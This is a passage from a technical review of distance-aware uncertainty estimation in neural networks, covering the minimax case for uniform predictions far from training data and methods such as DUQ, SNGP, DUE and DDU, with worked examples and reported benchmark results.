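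The proof covers only the cases where P(in) is 0 or 1, because it assigns every input either to the domain or to the outside. For values in between, the formula can be wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the trained model is certain of class A, and the input has an even chance of being in the domain. The formula gives A a probability of 0.75. If every input outside the domain is a B, then A and B are equally likely, and the formula's expected Brier score is 0.625, which is worse than the 0.5 a uniform prediction would score. The minimax prediction in this example gives A a probability equal to P(in) or 0.5, whichever is larger. It still depends on P(in), so the main conclusion holds.

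How well that conclusion holds depends on how close the situation is to the worst case. Liu and colleagues (2022) note that a uniform prediction is conservative. It suits a model of cancer prognosis, where the true class might be a different cancer that needs a completely different treatment. It is too cautious when a classifier with a "truck" class is shown a pickup truck, because leaning towards "truck" is sensible there.

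The game also requires nature to choose one of the K labels. If a classifier with ten animal and vehicle labels is shown a house number, none of its labels is correct, so the Brier score is undefined. A uniform prediction is still a useful warning, but the theorem does not show that it is optimal.

### From membership to distance

Liu and colleagues then say that estimating P(in) requires "a good notion of the distance" between the input and the training data, in a suitable metric. They do not derive this step, and distance plays no role in the game. Nature is equally free just outside the domain and far from it, so the best prediction becomes uniform at the boundary and stays uniform beyond it.

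Distance in a fixed metric can rank inputs wrongly. Suppose each input is one sensor reading. One sensor gives readings between 0 and 1 and supplied 1,000 training examples. Another gives readings between 100 and 200 and supplied only 11, spaced ten apart. A reading of 145 is inside the domain but 5 from the nearest training example, farther than a reading of 1.5, which is outside the domain but only about 0.5 away. More data would fix this by filling the gaps until every point inside the domain was very close to a training example. Image datasets are nowhere near that dense in pixel space.

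The claim could be made true by taking the "suitable" distance between two inputs to be the difference between their values of P(in). Distance from the training data would then track P(in) perfectly, but nobody could compute it without already knowing P(in).

In 2022 Liu and colleagues tried to connect numerical distance, which a network can measure, with distance in meaning. They showed that if a network preserves numerical distance within fixed factors, it also preserves any well-defined distance in meaning, within looser factors that depend on how far the two distances disagree. These looser factors can guarantee very little. Suppose a sentence and its negation are 1 apart numerically and 10 apart in meaning, while two paraphrases are 10 apart numerically and 1 apart in meaning. A network that preserves numerical distance exactly puts the paraphrases ten times as far apart as the sentence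 and its negation, yet it still satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition for distance in meaning, with factors of 0.1 and 10.

A much better argument for distance also assumes smoothness, meaning that the true class probabilities change only gradually from one input to the next. Suppose there are two classes, the probability of A is 1 at the nearest training point, and it can change by at most 0.25 per unit of distance. Nature can then lower the probability of A to no lower than 0.75 at distance 1 and 0.5 at distance 2. The safest prediction for A is therefore 0.75 at distance 1 and 0.5 from distance 2 onwards. Confidence now falls steadily with distance as a result of the game, without a separate rule to make it fall.

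This version needs a metric in which labels change gradually, and a limit on how fast they change. Pixel distance is a doubtful choice, since a few altered pixels can turn a 3 into an 8. Liu and colleagues recommend distance from the decision boundary when new inputs come from the same source as the training data and the aim is to find ambiguous ones. They prefer distance from the training data for safety-critical uses in which the inputs may change. Critics object to distance as a target on other grounds too, but even its supporters have to define "distance from the training data".

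### Mean distance and nearest distance

In 2022, Liu and colleagues defined a model as distance aware if its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the mean distance from the input to the training data. This definition fails when the training data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The centre is 1 away from every training point, but a point on the circle has a mean distance of 4/π, or about 1.27, because most of the other points are more than 1 away from it. A model whose uncertainty increased with mean distance would therefore be more certain at the centre, where there are no data, than at the training points.

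Liu and colleagues had used the mean squared distance in 2020, which is worse because the centre now counts as closer to the data than a training point does, with a score of 1 against 2. For straight-line distance, the mean squared distance from x to a dataset equals the squared distance from x to the average training point, plus a constant. Uncertainty would therefore depend only on how far an input is from that average. For a classifier with two well-separated classes, the average lies in the gap between them, so uncertainty would be lowest there.

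A Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel does not meet the definition, although both papers offer it as a model that does. The kernel gives two points at distance r a similarity of exp(−r²/2). If noise-free training points fill the circle, the variance of the predictions is about 0.21 at the centre and 0 on the circle, and it approaches 1 far away. These locations are in order of increasing mean distance from the training points, so the variance is not monotonic in that distance. The Gaussian process behaves sensibly here, so the problem is with the definition.

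Ataei and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring distance to the nearest training point. Their definition requires uncertainty to rise whenever an input moves a small step directly away from that point. The centre of the circle is then 1 away from the data, and every training point is 0 away. The drawback is that stray training points can have a large effect. A single house number left by mistake among the training photographs would make similar house numbers count as familiar.

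Their condition is also local, meaning that it compares an input only with its immediate surroundings, so a model can satisfy it and still be more uncertain close to one training point than far from another. They measure the property as the share of test inputs at which a small step away from the nearest training point does not lower the uncertainty. A model with the same uncertainty everywhere would score perfectly, so this figure means little without a check on the size of the errors.

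### Worst-case error bounds

Ataei and colleagues made the smoothness assumption explicit in the error bounds they published in October 2025 for regression, where the network predicts a number. The simple triangle-inequality bound given earlier is valid but loose, so they tightened it by computing errors separately for the two parts of their network, K-DAREK.

The first part passes each input coordinate through its own small spectrally normalized network and sums the outputs. Its error bound is a Lipschitz constant times the distance from each coordinate to the nearest stored training value, summed over the coordinates. The second part consists of splines fixed at selected training points, called knots. Between knots, a classical formula bounds the interpolation error by a product of the distances to nearby knots, and the method adds the errors observed at the knots during training. Since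 the splines can magnify an error from the first part, the total bound is the spline error plus the splines' Lipschitz constant times the first part's error.

Because the first part treats coordinates separately, its error bound can be zero at inputs that are not training points. If the stored training points are (0,0) and (1,1), the input (0,1) matches a stored value in each coordinate, so the bound is zero even though the nearest training point is a distance of 1 away. Only the spline part can detect that the combination is new.

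Ataei and colleagues estimate the true function's Lipschitz constant from the training data, which can make the bound too small. For noise-free data, the steepest slope between two training points is at most the true constant and can easily be lower. In one experiment, the function was 10 cos(x), whose true constant is 10. Five training points at successive multiples of π would give an estimate of only 6.4, but the experiment used 50 points, and all the true test values fell within the bounds. In a simulation of vehicles avoiding one another, the method lowered the average collision rate from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent. These results support using distance as a guide to uncertainty when the target is smooth and the inputs are physical quantities. They are weaker evidence for photographs, where a limit on how fast labels change is hard to establish.

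### How DUQ works

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces the softmax layer with a direct measurement of distance. It revives the RBF networks of the 1990s, which researchers had abandoned because their stored points drifted during training and their gradients tended to vanish. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, who developed DUQ, make no formal claim that uncertainty should grow with distance.

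Each class c has a stored point e_c, called its centroid, which is a vector of n numbers. It also has its own weight matrix W_c, which converts the features f(x) into a vector of the same length. DUQ compares the two with an RBF kernel:

K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²) )

The kernel value is 1 when the converted features coincide with the centroid, and it approaches 0 as they move away. The length scale σ sets how quickly it falls. The main image experiments used σ = 0.1. With this setting, the kernel value is 0.61 when the features' coordinates differ from the centroid's by a root mean square of 0.1. It falls to 0.14 at a difference of 0.2 and to 0.01 at 0.3.

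DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as its certainty score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the kernel values do not have to sum to 1, so they can all be close to zero. This lets DUQ indicate that an input fits none of the classes.

Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the loss is

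−Σ_c [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

The first term pulls an example towards its class's centroid, and the second pushes it away from the other centroids. Each class has its own W_c, so a feature can matter for one class and not for another.

The centroids follow the data through a moving average instead of gradient descent. After each batch of training examples, DUQ updates a running count n_c and a running total m_c for every class:

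1. Multiply the old n_c by γ and add (1 − γ) times the number of class-c examples in the batch.
2. Multiply the old m_c by γ and add (1 − γ) times the sum of their vectors W_c f(x).
3. Set e_c = m_c / n_c.

With γ between 0.99 and 0.999, the centroid averages over roughly the last hundred to thousand batches, which keeps it steady. If a batch contains no examples of a class, the count and the total shrink by the same factor, so the centroid does not move. Strictly, the average minimizes only the part of the loss that pulls examples towards their own centroid, although Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe the update as minimizing the loss for a fixed network. Without an ordinary penalty on large weights, the push from the other classes would drive the centroids ever further apart.

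Using a single centroid per class raises the circle problem again. If the features of a class formed a ring, their average would lie in the empty middle, and DUQ would be most certain there. The loss discourages this by pulling all the features of a class towards its centroid. One centroid can then represent the class adequately, but the loss also encourages the network to discard differences between members of the class. DUQ therefore adds the two-sided gradient penalty to resist feature collapse.

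### What the original experiments found

On the two moons dataset, DUQ's certainty was high on the crescents and low everywhere else. Without the penalty, or with a one-sided version, regions of high certainty extended well beyond the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why the penalty works. They also tried a reversible feature extractor, which cannot collapse. It did well on the two moons, but on larger problems they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it.

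They then tested two pairs of image datasets. In the first pair, the familiar images were FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and the OOD images were MNIST (handwritten digits). The second was CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The AUROC results were:

| Method | FashionMNIST vs MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
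| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Likelihood ratio (generative model) | 0.994 | 0.930 |

The distance-based output and the penalty contributed differently in the two experiments. On clothing against digits, the distance-based output alone raised the AUROC by 0.105. The best penalty added 0.007, about the size of the variation between runs, and heavier penalties brought the AUROC below its unpenalized value. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the distance-based output without the penalty did worse than softmax, and the penalty then added 0.066. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters more here because the large variation within CIFAR-10 classes makes collapsing their features more useful to the network.

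The penalty lowered DUQ's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2 to 93.2 per cent, compared with 94.1 for a softmax network and 95.2 for an ensemble. It also made training nearly as slow as training five networks. At inference, however, DUQ took 25 per cent longer than one softmax network and was about four times as fast as the ensemble.

The penalty's weight is hard to choose because accuracy on familiar images favours a small weight or none. For FashionMNIST, the authors chose the weight that best detected images from a third dataset, NotMNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used no OOD images and chose the weight for which the certainty score best separated right from wrong predictions on familiar images. The second method is easier to justify for a classifier whose future inputs nobody can sample.

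In a test closer to practical use, the researchers mixed familiar and OOD test images, counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong, and measured accuracy as they discarded more and more of the least certain images. DUQ beat the ensemble on the mix of clothing and digits, although the ensemble was 1.2 percentage points more accurate on clothing alone. The two performed about equally on the mix of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

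DUQ's original advantage over a single softmax network did not carry over to a stronger architecture. Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison in 2021 with a larger network and 25 runs. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.937 against SVHN, while plain softmax reached 0.944. Softmax also did better against two other OOD sets, CIFAR-100 (0.894 to 0.859) and Tiny ImageNet (0.884 to 0.868), and was more accurate (96.0 per cent to 94.6). This reversal fits a warning by Postels and co-authors, which Gillis and Trappenberg repeat in their 2026 survey, that the reliability of such methods depends on architecture and training choices. DUQ has also been hard to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that versions with the gradient penalty failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

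### One score for ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

DUQ's certainty score does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out. Suppose two centroids differ by 0.6 per coordinate, both classes use the same weight matrix, and σ is 0.1. An ambiguous digit halfway between the centroids is 0.3 per coordinate from each, so both kernel values are 0.01. An unfamiliar image that is 0.3 per coordinate from one centroid, on the side away from the other, also scores 0.01. The exponential falls so quickly that a point between two classes scores as low as a point beyond them.

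Van Amersfoort and colleagues had a partial answer. During training, each ambiguous example placed that far from both centroids adds at least 4.5 to the loss, whichever label it has. If such examples are common, the network can reduce the loss by moving the centroids closer together. In a test with two overlapping Gaussian classes, DUQ learned to express the ambiguity this way.

The score is still a single number, so an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one can get the same score. For an input that belongs equally often to two classes, the loss is lowest when both kernel values are 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5. An unfamiliar input that lies about 0.12 from one centroid and far from all the others also scores 0.5. The second-largest kernel value would distinguish the two cases, but DUQ keeps only the largest. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell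 the two kinds of uncertainty apart. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, treats the score as a measure of total uncertainty.

The distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs may not matter when deciding whether to pass a scan to a doctor, because a doctor should check both. It matters when researchers use uncertainty to choose which images to label next, because the model learns something new from a label for an unfamiliar image but very little from a label for a digit that could be either a 3 or an 8.

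## SNGP and DUE: a Gaussian process on constrained features

A Gaussian process estimates the logit for each class and gives a variance for that estimate, whereas DUQ gives a single certainty score. The variance is large wherever training features are sparse, regardless of the estimated logit. Liu and colleagues introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) in 2020, and van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) in 2021. Both methods put a Gaussian process on the features of a residual network trained with spectral normalization. Exact Gaussian processes are too slow for large datasets, so both methods approximate one, and they differ mainly in how they do it.

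### How the variance depends on feature distance

Before seeing any labels, a Gaussian process assumes that the unknown function takes similar values at similar inputs. SNGP measures similarity with the RBF kernel, applied to features:

k(x, x′) = exp( −‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / 2 )

Each training label reduces the uncertainty about the function at inputs similar to its own. Let K be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training points, and k* the list of similarities between a new input x and each training point. The uncertainty that remains at x is

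V(x) = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + τI)⁻¹ k*

where τ is a noise term that allows for imperfect labels. The first part equals 1 and is the uncertainty without any data. The second part is the reduction due to the training points.

With one training point, τ = 0.1 and a new input at feature distance r, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−r²)/1.1, which is about 0.09 at distance 0, 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. If the training target is y, the estimate is about 0.91y at distance 0, 0.55y at distance 1 and 0.01y at distance 3. Far from the data, every logit is therefore close to zero and the classes get nearly equal probabilities, in line with the minimax argument.

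Under feature collapse, the network can map an OOD input to the same features as the training point. Then r is 0, and the input gets the same variance as the training point, 0.09. SNGP also constrains the feature extractor to prevent this.

### Random Fourier features

The exact formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per training point. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the work grows with the cube of the number of images. SNGP avoids this by replacing the kernel with a fixed layer of D cosine units, called random Fourier features:

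φᵢ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ)

The entries of each vector wᵢ come from a standard normal distribution, and each offset bᵢ is uniform between 0 and 2π. SNGP draws them before training and never changes them.

The dot product φ(x) · φ(x′) approximates k(x, x′) because of the identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). The random offset makes cos(A + B) average to zero. The difference A − B equals w · (f(x) − f(x′)), which is normally distributed with standard deviation r, so cos(A − B) averages to exp(−r²/2), which is the kernel.

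With finitely many units, the average is only approximate. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 units, which gives a typical error of about 0.03 in the similarity of two distant points. An input far from the training data can therefore look slightly similar to it, by an amount that fluctuates as the input moves. In a one-dimensional regression test in 2022, Liu and colleagues found that the approximation closely followed the exact Gaussian process, apart from these fluctuations.

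The logit for class c is φ(x) · β_c, where β_c is a vector of learned weights. Apart from the fixed cosines, this is an ordinary output layer, so the whole network can train as usual with gradient descent and the cross-entropy loss. Because cosines are bounded, the logits cannot grow without limit as the features move outward, which removes the failure that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks with linear output layers.

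The 2020 image experiments included two steps that are not in the theory. A random projection reduced the 640 features to 128, and layer normalization subtracted each feature vector's mean and divided the result by its standard deviation. Layer normalization gives the same output for two vectors that differ only in scale, so it discards some of the distance that spectral normalization is meant to preserve. Liu and colleagues report that performance was not sensitive to these settings.

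### The Laplace approximation

So far the layer gives only a logit. To get a variance, SNGP treats the output weights β as uncertain and estimates their distribution given the training labels. In classification, this distribution has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian's spread depends on how sharply the loss curves there. It is small in directions where a small change to the weights would raise the loss a lot, because the data determine the weights well in those directions.

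For two classes, the inverse of this Gaussian's covariance, called the precision matrix, is

P = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to one of the classes for training point i. The variance of the logit at a new input is φ(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ φ(x). P has 1,024 rows and columns however large the dataset is, and each training example adds one term to it. The complete method is:

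1. Draw the random vectors wᵢ and offsets bᵢ, and fix them.
2. Train the feature extractor and β together, applying spectral normalization at every step.
3. During the last pass through the training data, add each batch's terms to P.
4. Invert P once, at the end of training.
5. For a new input, compute φ(x), the logits and the variance in a single pass.

Strictly, the features should stay fixed while P accumulates. Liu and colleagues let training continue during the last pass and found no significant effect, probably because the features had settled by then. The 2020 version kept a separate precision matrix for each class. It also allowed P to be a moving average over batches, which estimates the contribution of a typical batch instead of the total over the dataset.

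### Why confident training points count for little

With a squared-error loss, every training point has a weight of 1 in P, and the variance equals V(x)/τ. The division by τ changes the scale but not the ranking of inputs. In classification the weight is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a training point classified at 0.5 but only 0.0099 for one classified at 0.99. The table repeats the example with one training point and τ = 0.1, using the same scale as before:

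| Training point | Weight | V at distance 0 | V at distance 1 | V at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error loss | 1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Classified at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Classified at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Classified at 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A confidently classified training point hardly reduces the variance, even at its own location, because its label provides little information about the exact logit. For example, logits of 5 and 6 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.998, so a correct label is almost equally likely under both.

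The variance also depends on how confidently the model classifies the training points, which makes it a less direct measure of distance from the training data. If two regions contain the same number of training points, the variance will be higher in the one where the model classifies them more confidently. Training for longer can also raise the variance, because it usually pushes the predicted probabilities on training images closer to 1.

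Large datasets offset much of this. About a hundred nearby points classified at 0.99 have the same effect as one point with weight 1, and bring the variance at their location back to 0.09. If the model classified all 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class at 0.9999 and gave them the same features, their total weight would be 0.5 and the variance there would be 0.17. Liu and colleagues set τ to 0.001 instead of 0.1, which would lower the variance to 0.002. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on τ and the model's confidence as well as on distance.

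### From variance to probabilities

SNGP now has a logit and a variance and has to turn them into a probability. The correct probability is the average of the softmax output over all plausible logits, which has no exact formula. In 2020, Liu and colleagues estimated it from ten random draws of the logits. This is cheap, because only the softmax has to be repeated and not the pass through the network. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used the mean-field approximation, which needs no random draws:

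p(y|x) = softmax( logits / √(1 + λ · variance) )

with λ usually set to π/8, or about 0.39. A large variance shrinks the logits towards zero and so moves the probabilities closer together. In a two-class problem with a single logit of 4, the probability of the likelier class is 0.982 if the variance is 0. It falls to 0.967 at a variance of 1, 0.858 at 10 and 0.653 at 100.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted class, and it makes the probabilities equal only if the logits are already equal or the variance is infinite. A nearly uniform prediction far from the data therefore requires the logits themselves to shrink toward zero, as they did in the example with one training point.

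The formula resembles temperature scaling, but the divisor varies by input. Its overall size depends on the kernel's amplitude, a constant that multiplies all the similarities. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing the amplitude on a small set of familiar validation images. It affects calibration but had little influence on OOD detection in their experiments, which makes sense because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

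For OOD detection, the 2020 paper used another score, the Dempster-Shafer metric. With K classes and logits h₁ to h_K, it is

u(x) = K / (K + Σ exp(h_c))

With ten classes, u is 0.5 if all the logits are zero and 0.003 if one logit is 8 and the rest are zero. Unlike softmax, u also depends on the overall level of the logits. If all ten logits are 5, softmax gives a uniform prediction, but u is only 0.007. An input that resembles every class therefore counts as familiar and one that resembles none counts as unfamiliar, provided that the logits approach zero away from the training data.

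### Two ovals and two moons

Liu and colleagues compared five models on two toy problems in the plane. "Two ovals" has two long, flat Gaussian classes that a straight line can separate, and "two moons" is the pair of crescents described earlier. Each class had 500 training points, and a separate cluster of OOD points was not used in training. The neural networks had 12 residual layers of 128 units. The models classified the test data almost perfectly.

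The standard for comparison was an exact Gaussian process on the raw coordinates, which is feasible with two input variables and a thousand points. Its predictions were certain on the training data and uncertain everywhere else, including at the OOD cluster. Two other methods were an ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units. Both were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes and were confident about the OOD points.

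A network with the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalization did only somewhat better. Its uncertainty still depended heavily on distance from the boundary, probably because of feature collapse. SNGP's uncertainty looked much like that of the exact Gaussian process.

The main plots in the 2020 paper exaggerated the contrast by showing different quantities for different models. They showed the variance of the logit for the three Gaussian process models, but how close the predicted probability was to 0.5 for the ensemble and dropout. An appendix plotted the probability-based measure for every model, and there the decision boundary had a stronger influence on the Gaussian process models' uncertainty too. This is unavoidable because the logit is zero on the boundary, which makes the probability 0.5 whatever the variance is. The 2022 paper used one probability-based measure throughout,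 and SNGP still resembled the exact Gaussian process more than the other networks did.

The toy networks also come much closer to meeting the assumptions of the bi-Lipschitz theorem than image classifiers do. They expand two coordinates to 128 and keep that number, so they don't downsample or lose dimensions. The experiments show that the two parts of SNGP can work together as intended under these favourable conditions. The ablation experiments, which remove one part at a time, test whether the same holds for photographs.

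### DUE and deep kernel learning

DUE is a form of deep kernel learning, an older approach that trains a network jointly with a Gaussian process on the network's features. It approximates the Gaussian process with a small number m of inducing points, which are artificial points in feature space that stand in for the full training set. For each inducing point, DUE learns a location and a Gaussian distribution over the function's value there. It then uses these distributions to predict the function's value at a new input.

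Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which has two terms. One rewards the model for giving high probability to the training labels, and the other penalizes the learned distributions for departing from the Gaussian process prior. With N training points, the computation grows in proportion to m²N instead of N³.

Before training, DUE passes a random subset of the training data through the untrained network and groups the resulting features into m clusters. The cluster centres become the initial inducing points, and the average distance between the features sets the kernel's initial length scale. DUE then trains the network, inducing points and kernel settings together, without the separate phase of ordinary training that earlier versions of deep kernel learning needed first.

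On CIFAR-10, using more than ten inducing points did not significantly change DUE's accuracy or likelihood. This makes DUE more like DUQ than one might expect from a Gaussian process, because its variance depends on the distances to ten learned points, an average of one per class, and only indirectly on the distances to the 50,000 training images. An unusual in-distribution image and an OOD image at the same distances from those points would get the same variance.

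van Amersfoort and colleagues also explain why deep kernel learning is prone to feature collapse. Its objective contains a complexity penalty, log |K + σ²I|, where the bars denote the determinant and σ² is the noise variance. The penalty becomes smaller as the training features move closer together. With two training points and σ² = 0.1, the determinant is 1.21 if their features are far apart and 0.21 if they coincide. Training can therefore improve the objective by squeezing the features together, as long as the model still fits the labels.

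The determinant involves only training points, so the penalty does not act on OOD inputs directly. The penalty encourages the network to ignore the ways training inputs vary, and an OOD input that is unusual in one of those ways can then have features close to those of the training inputs.

Like SNGP, DUE uses residual connections with spectral normalization, but it also applies the normalization to batch normalization layers, whereas SNGP normalizes only the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues added this step because they found that the batch normalization layers of ordinary trained ResNets had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12, with 95 per cent of the channels above 1. DUE also places the Gaussian process on all 640 features, while GPDNN, an earlier method of the same kind, compressed them to 25.

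### Which approximation behaves well away from the data

Van Amersfoort and colleagues mainly object that random Fourier features make SNGP too certain when the training set is large. The model has only 1,024 output weights per class, and its prediction at any input is a fixed combination of them. Once the data determine all the weights, they also determine the prediction everywhere, including in regions without data. With only two cosine units, two noise-free labels would generally be enough to determine both weights. In an exact Gaussian process, labels in one region never fully determine the function elsewhere.

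The inducing-point approximation keeps this property of the exact process. Suppose there is one inducing point, and let S be the variance at that point after training, on a scale where 1 means no information. At feature distance r from the point, the variance is 1 − (1 − S) exp(−r²). Unlimited data near the point would reduce S to 0, but the variance at distance 3 would still be 0.9999.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a regression problem with two clusters of training points and a gap between them. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on a thousand points, but with a million, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from its uncertainty among the data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap was about the same in both cases.

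In 2022, Liu and colleagues used the same toy problem to point out a weakness of inducing points. Away from the data, the estimates of the exact process and the random-feature version both returned to zero, apart from ripples in the latter. The estimate of a variational Gaussian process, the type DUE uses, depended on where the inducing points were and did not return to zero. Liu and colleagues did not claim that their approximation was better overall, and they noted that newer variational methods might correct the problem. DUE learns a constant for each class, and the class's logit returns to that constant far from the data. If the constants differ, the prediction there will favour some classes over others.

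The first test shows that SNGP's variance can vanish where it should not, and the second shows that a variational model's estimate can be wrong where there is no data to correct it. Both tests used a single input variable and a regression loss.

In classification, the p(1 − p) weights should delay the loss of variance, since a million training points classified at 0.99 have a total weight of only about 10,000. A general fall in variance would leave the AUROC unchanged if unfamiliar inputs still had higher variance than familiar ones. It would harm the probabilities more, because the mean-field formula would no longer shrink the logits. The objection is sound in principle, but the toy example does not show how much it matters for image classifiers.

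The image results do not settle the question either. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, van Amersfoort and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.958 for DUE and 0.940 for SNGP, averaged over five runs, and attributed the gap to DUE's better approximation. DUE was slightly less accurate, at 95.6 per cent against 96.0. But in 2022 Liu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.960 for their own SNGP on the same pair, so the gap between the two SNGP implementations was larger than the gap between DUE and SNGP. The two papers' softmax baselines also differed, at 0.932 and 0.946. DUE and SNGP also treat batch normalization differently and used different spectral bounds (3 and 6), so even a reliable gap could have had another cause.

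DUE's other main test used medical data from a real programme for infants, with about 750 entries that each list a few facts about a patient. The task is to predict how much a treatment would change a patient's outcome. DUE makes one prediction with treatment and one without, takes the difference as the effect, and refers patients to an expert based on the variance of that difference.

Referring the 10 per cent of patients whose DUE predictions were most uncertain left an error of 0.48 on the rest, compared with 0.91 when 10 per cent were referred at random. For an ensemble of five networks designed for such problems, the errors were 0.76 and 1.14. DUE's uncertainty therefore helped identify patients with larger errors, and its predictions were more accurate than the ensemble's even with random referral.

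In a harder version, with a shift in the patient population and half the patients referred, DUE again had the lowest error, 1.05 against 1.63 for random referral. A competing network with dropout improved by a larger proportion, from 2.2 to 1.2. SNGP was not tested, so this comparison does not settle the dispute over approximations either. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that DUE's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, because its downsampling steps are not bi-Lipschitz.

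### Noisy labels and the averaging step

SNGP's variance describes epistemic uncertainty about the output weights. It does not model labeling errors, such as those made by annotators who often confuse two dog breeds but never mistake a dog for a truck. In 2021, Fortuin and co-authors, several of whom had worked on SNGP, proposed heteroscedastic SNGP (HetSNGP) to model such errors. "Heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies from one input to another.

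HetSNGP adds random noise to the logits from the Gaussian process, and the network predicts the noise's covariance matrix for each input. Because the noise can be correlated between logits, the model can represent a tendency to confuse particular classes. To make a prediction, HetSNGP samples many sets of noisy logits, applies softmax to each set and averages the results. During training, high predicted noise reduces the loss from a contradictory label, so there is less pressure on the network to distort its features to fit that label.

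The Gaussian process accounts for distance from the data, and the added noise accounts for ambiguity in the labels. Fortuin and co-authors reported better results than their baselines on several difficult test sets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images with artificial corruptions. However, the model learns to predict the noise covariance from the training data, so its value for an OOD input is no more reliable than any other prediction there.

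HetSNGP relies on random draws. SNGP avoids them with a mean-field formula, which can be inaccurate. Suppose two classes have independent logits with means of 4 and 0 and a variance of 10 each. The difference between the logits then has a variance of 20, and the correct probability for the likelier class is about 0.79. The mean-field formula uses a variance of 10 and gives 0.86.

In 2025 Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig proposed replacing the softmax with an output layer that applies a separate function to each logit, such as the cumulative normal distribution Φ, and then divides the results by their sum. The average of Φ over a Gaussian logit with mean m and variance v has an exact formula, Φ(m/√(1 + v)), so only the division by the sum still requires an approximation. They tested the change with several methods, including SNGP, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and reported better uncertainty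 estimates than softmax with random draws.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had found in preliminary experiments that nearly exact averaging did not meaningfully improve SNGP. But they kept the softmax, so the later gain may come from training with a different output function rather than from more accurate averaging.

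## DDU: a Gaussian density fitted after training

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), proposed by Mukhoti and colleagues in 2021, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalization and then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. DUQ, SNGP and DUE instead replace the softmax layer with one that measures distance. Mukhoti and colleagues argued that this replacement is unnecessary. If training already keeps the features of unfamiliar inputs away from those of familiar ones, a simple density estimate fitted to the training features afterward should be enough to detect unfamiliar inputs.

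Because DDU fits its density after training, it can keep the usual cross-entropy loss. DUQ needs a different loss, which did not converge on CIFAR-100 in the DDU paper's experiments, and SNGP adds settings for its kernel and random features. DDU also keeps the softmax output, which is a good guide to ambiguity among familiar inputs. Temperature scaling can improve the calibration of that output without affecting the density, which depends only on the features.

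### How DDU works

As in SNGP, the feature extractor is a residual network with spectral normalization. DDU adds two small changes to make it more sensitive to its input. The shortcut around a downsampling block usually uses only one pixel in each 2 by 2 group, so DDU averages all four. DDU also replaces ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Neither change restores the bi-Lipschitz guarantee. Averaging still erases a checkerboard pattern, and leaky ReLU can shrink a difference a hundredfold.

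The complete method is:

1. Train the network with the cross-entropy loss and apply spectral normalization at every step.
2. Pass the training set through the trained network once and record the feature vector z = f(x) of each example.
3. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of its feature vectors, and its share π_c of the training examples.
4. For a new input, compute the density q(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c), where N is the Gaussian density. A low value means high epistemic uncertainty.
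5. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax output as the aleatoric uncertainty.

DDU ignores the entropy when the density is low, because the softmax output is unreliable there. Steps 3 and 4 are Gaussian discriminant analysis, which the Mahalanobis detector of 2018 also used. Unlike that detector, DDU constrains the feature extractor and gives each class its own covariance matrix. It also doesn't perturb the input pixels, combine several layers or tune on OOD images.

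### Why DDU uses two scores

In the earlier two-class example, the features were centred at (0,0) and (4,0). The table gives both DDU scores for four points, using natural logarithms:

| Features | Softmax entropy | Log density | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.003 | −2.5 | familiar and clear |
| (2, 0) | 0.693 | −3.8 | familiar but ambiguous |
| (0, 8) | 0.003 | −34.5 | unfamiliar |
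| (2, 8) | 0.693 | −35.8 | unfamiliar |

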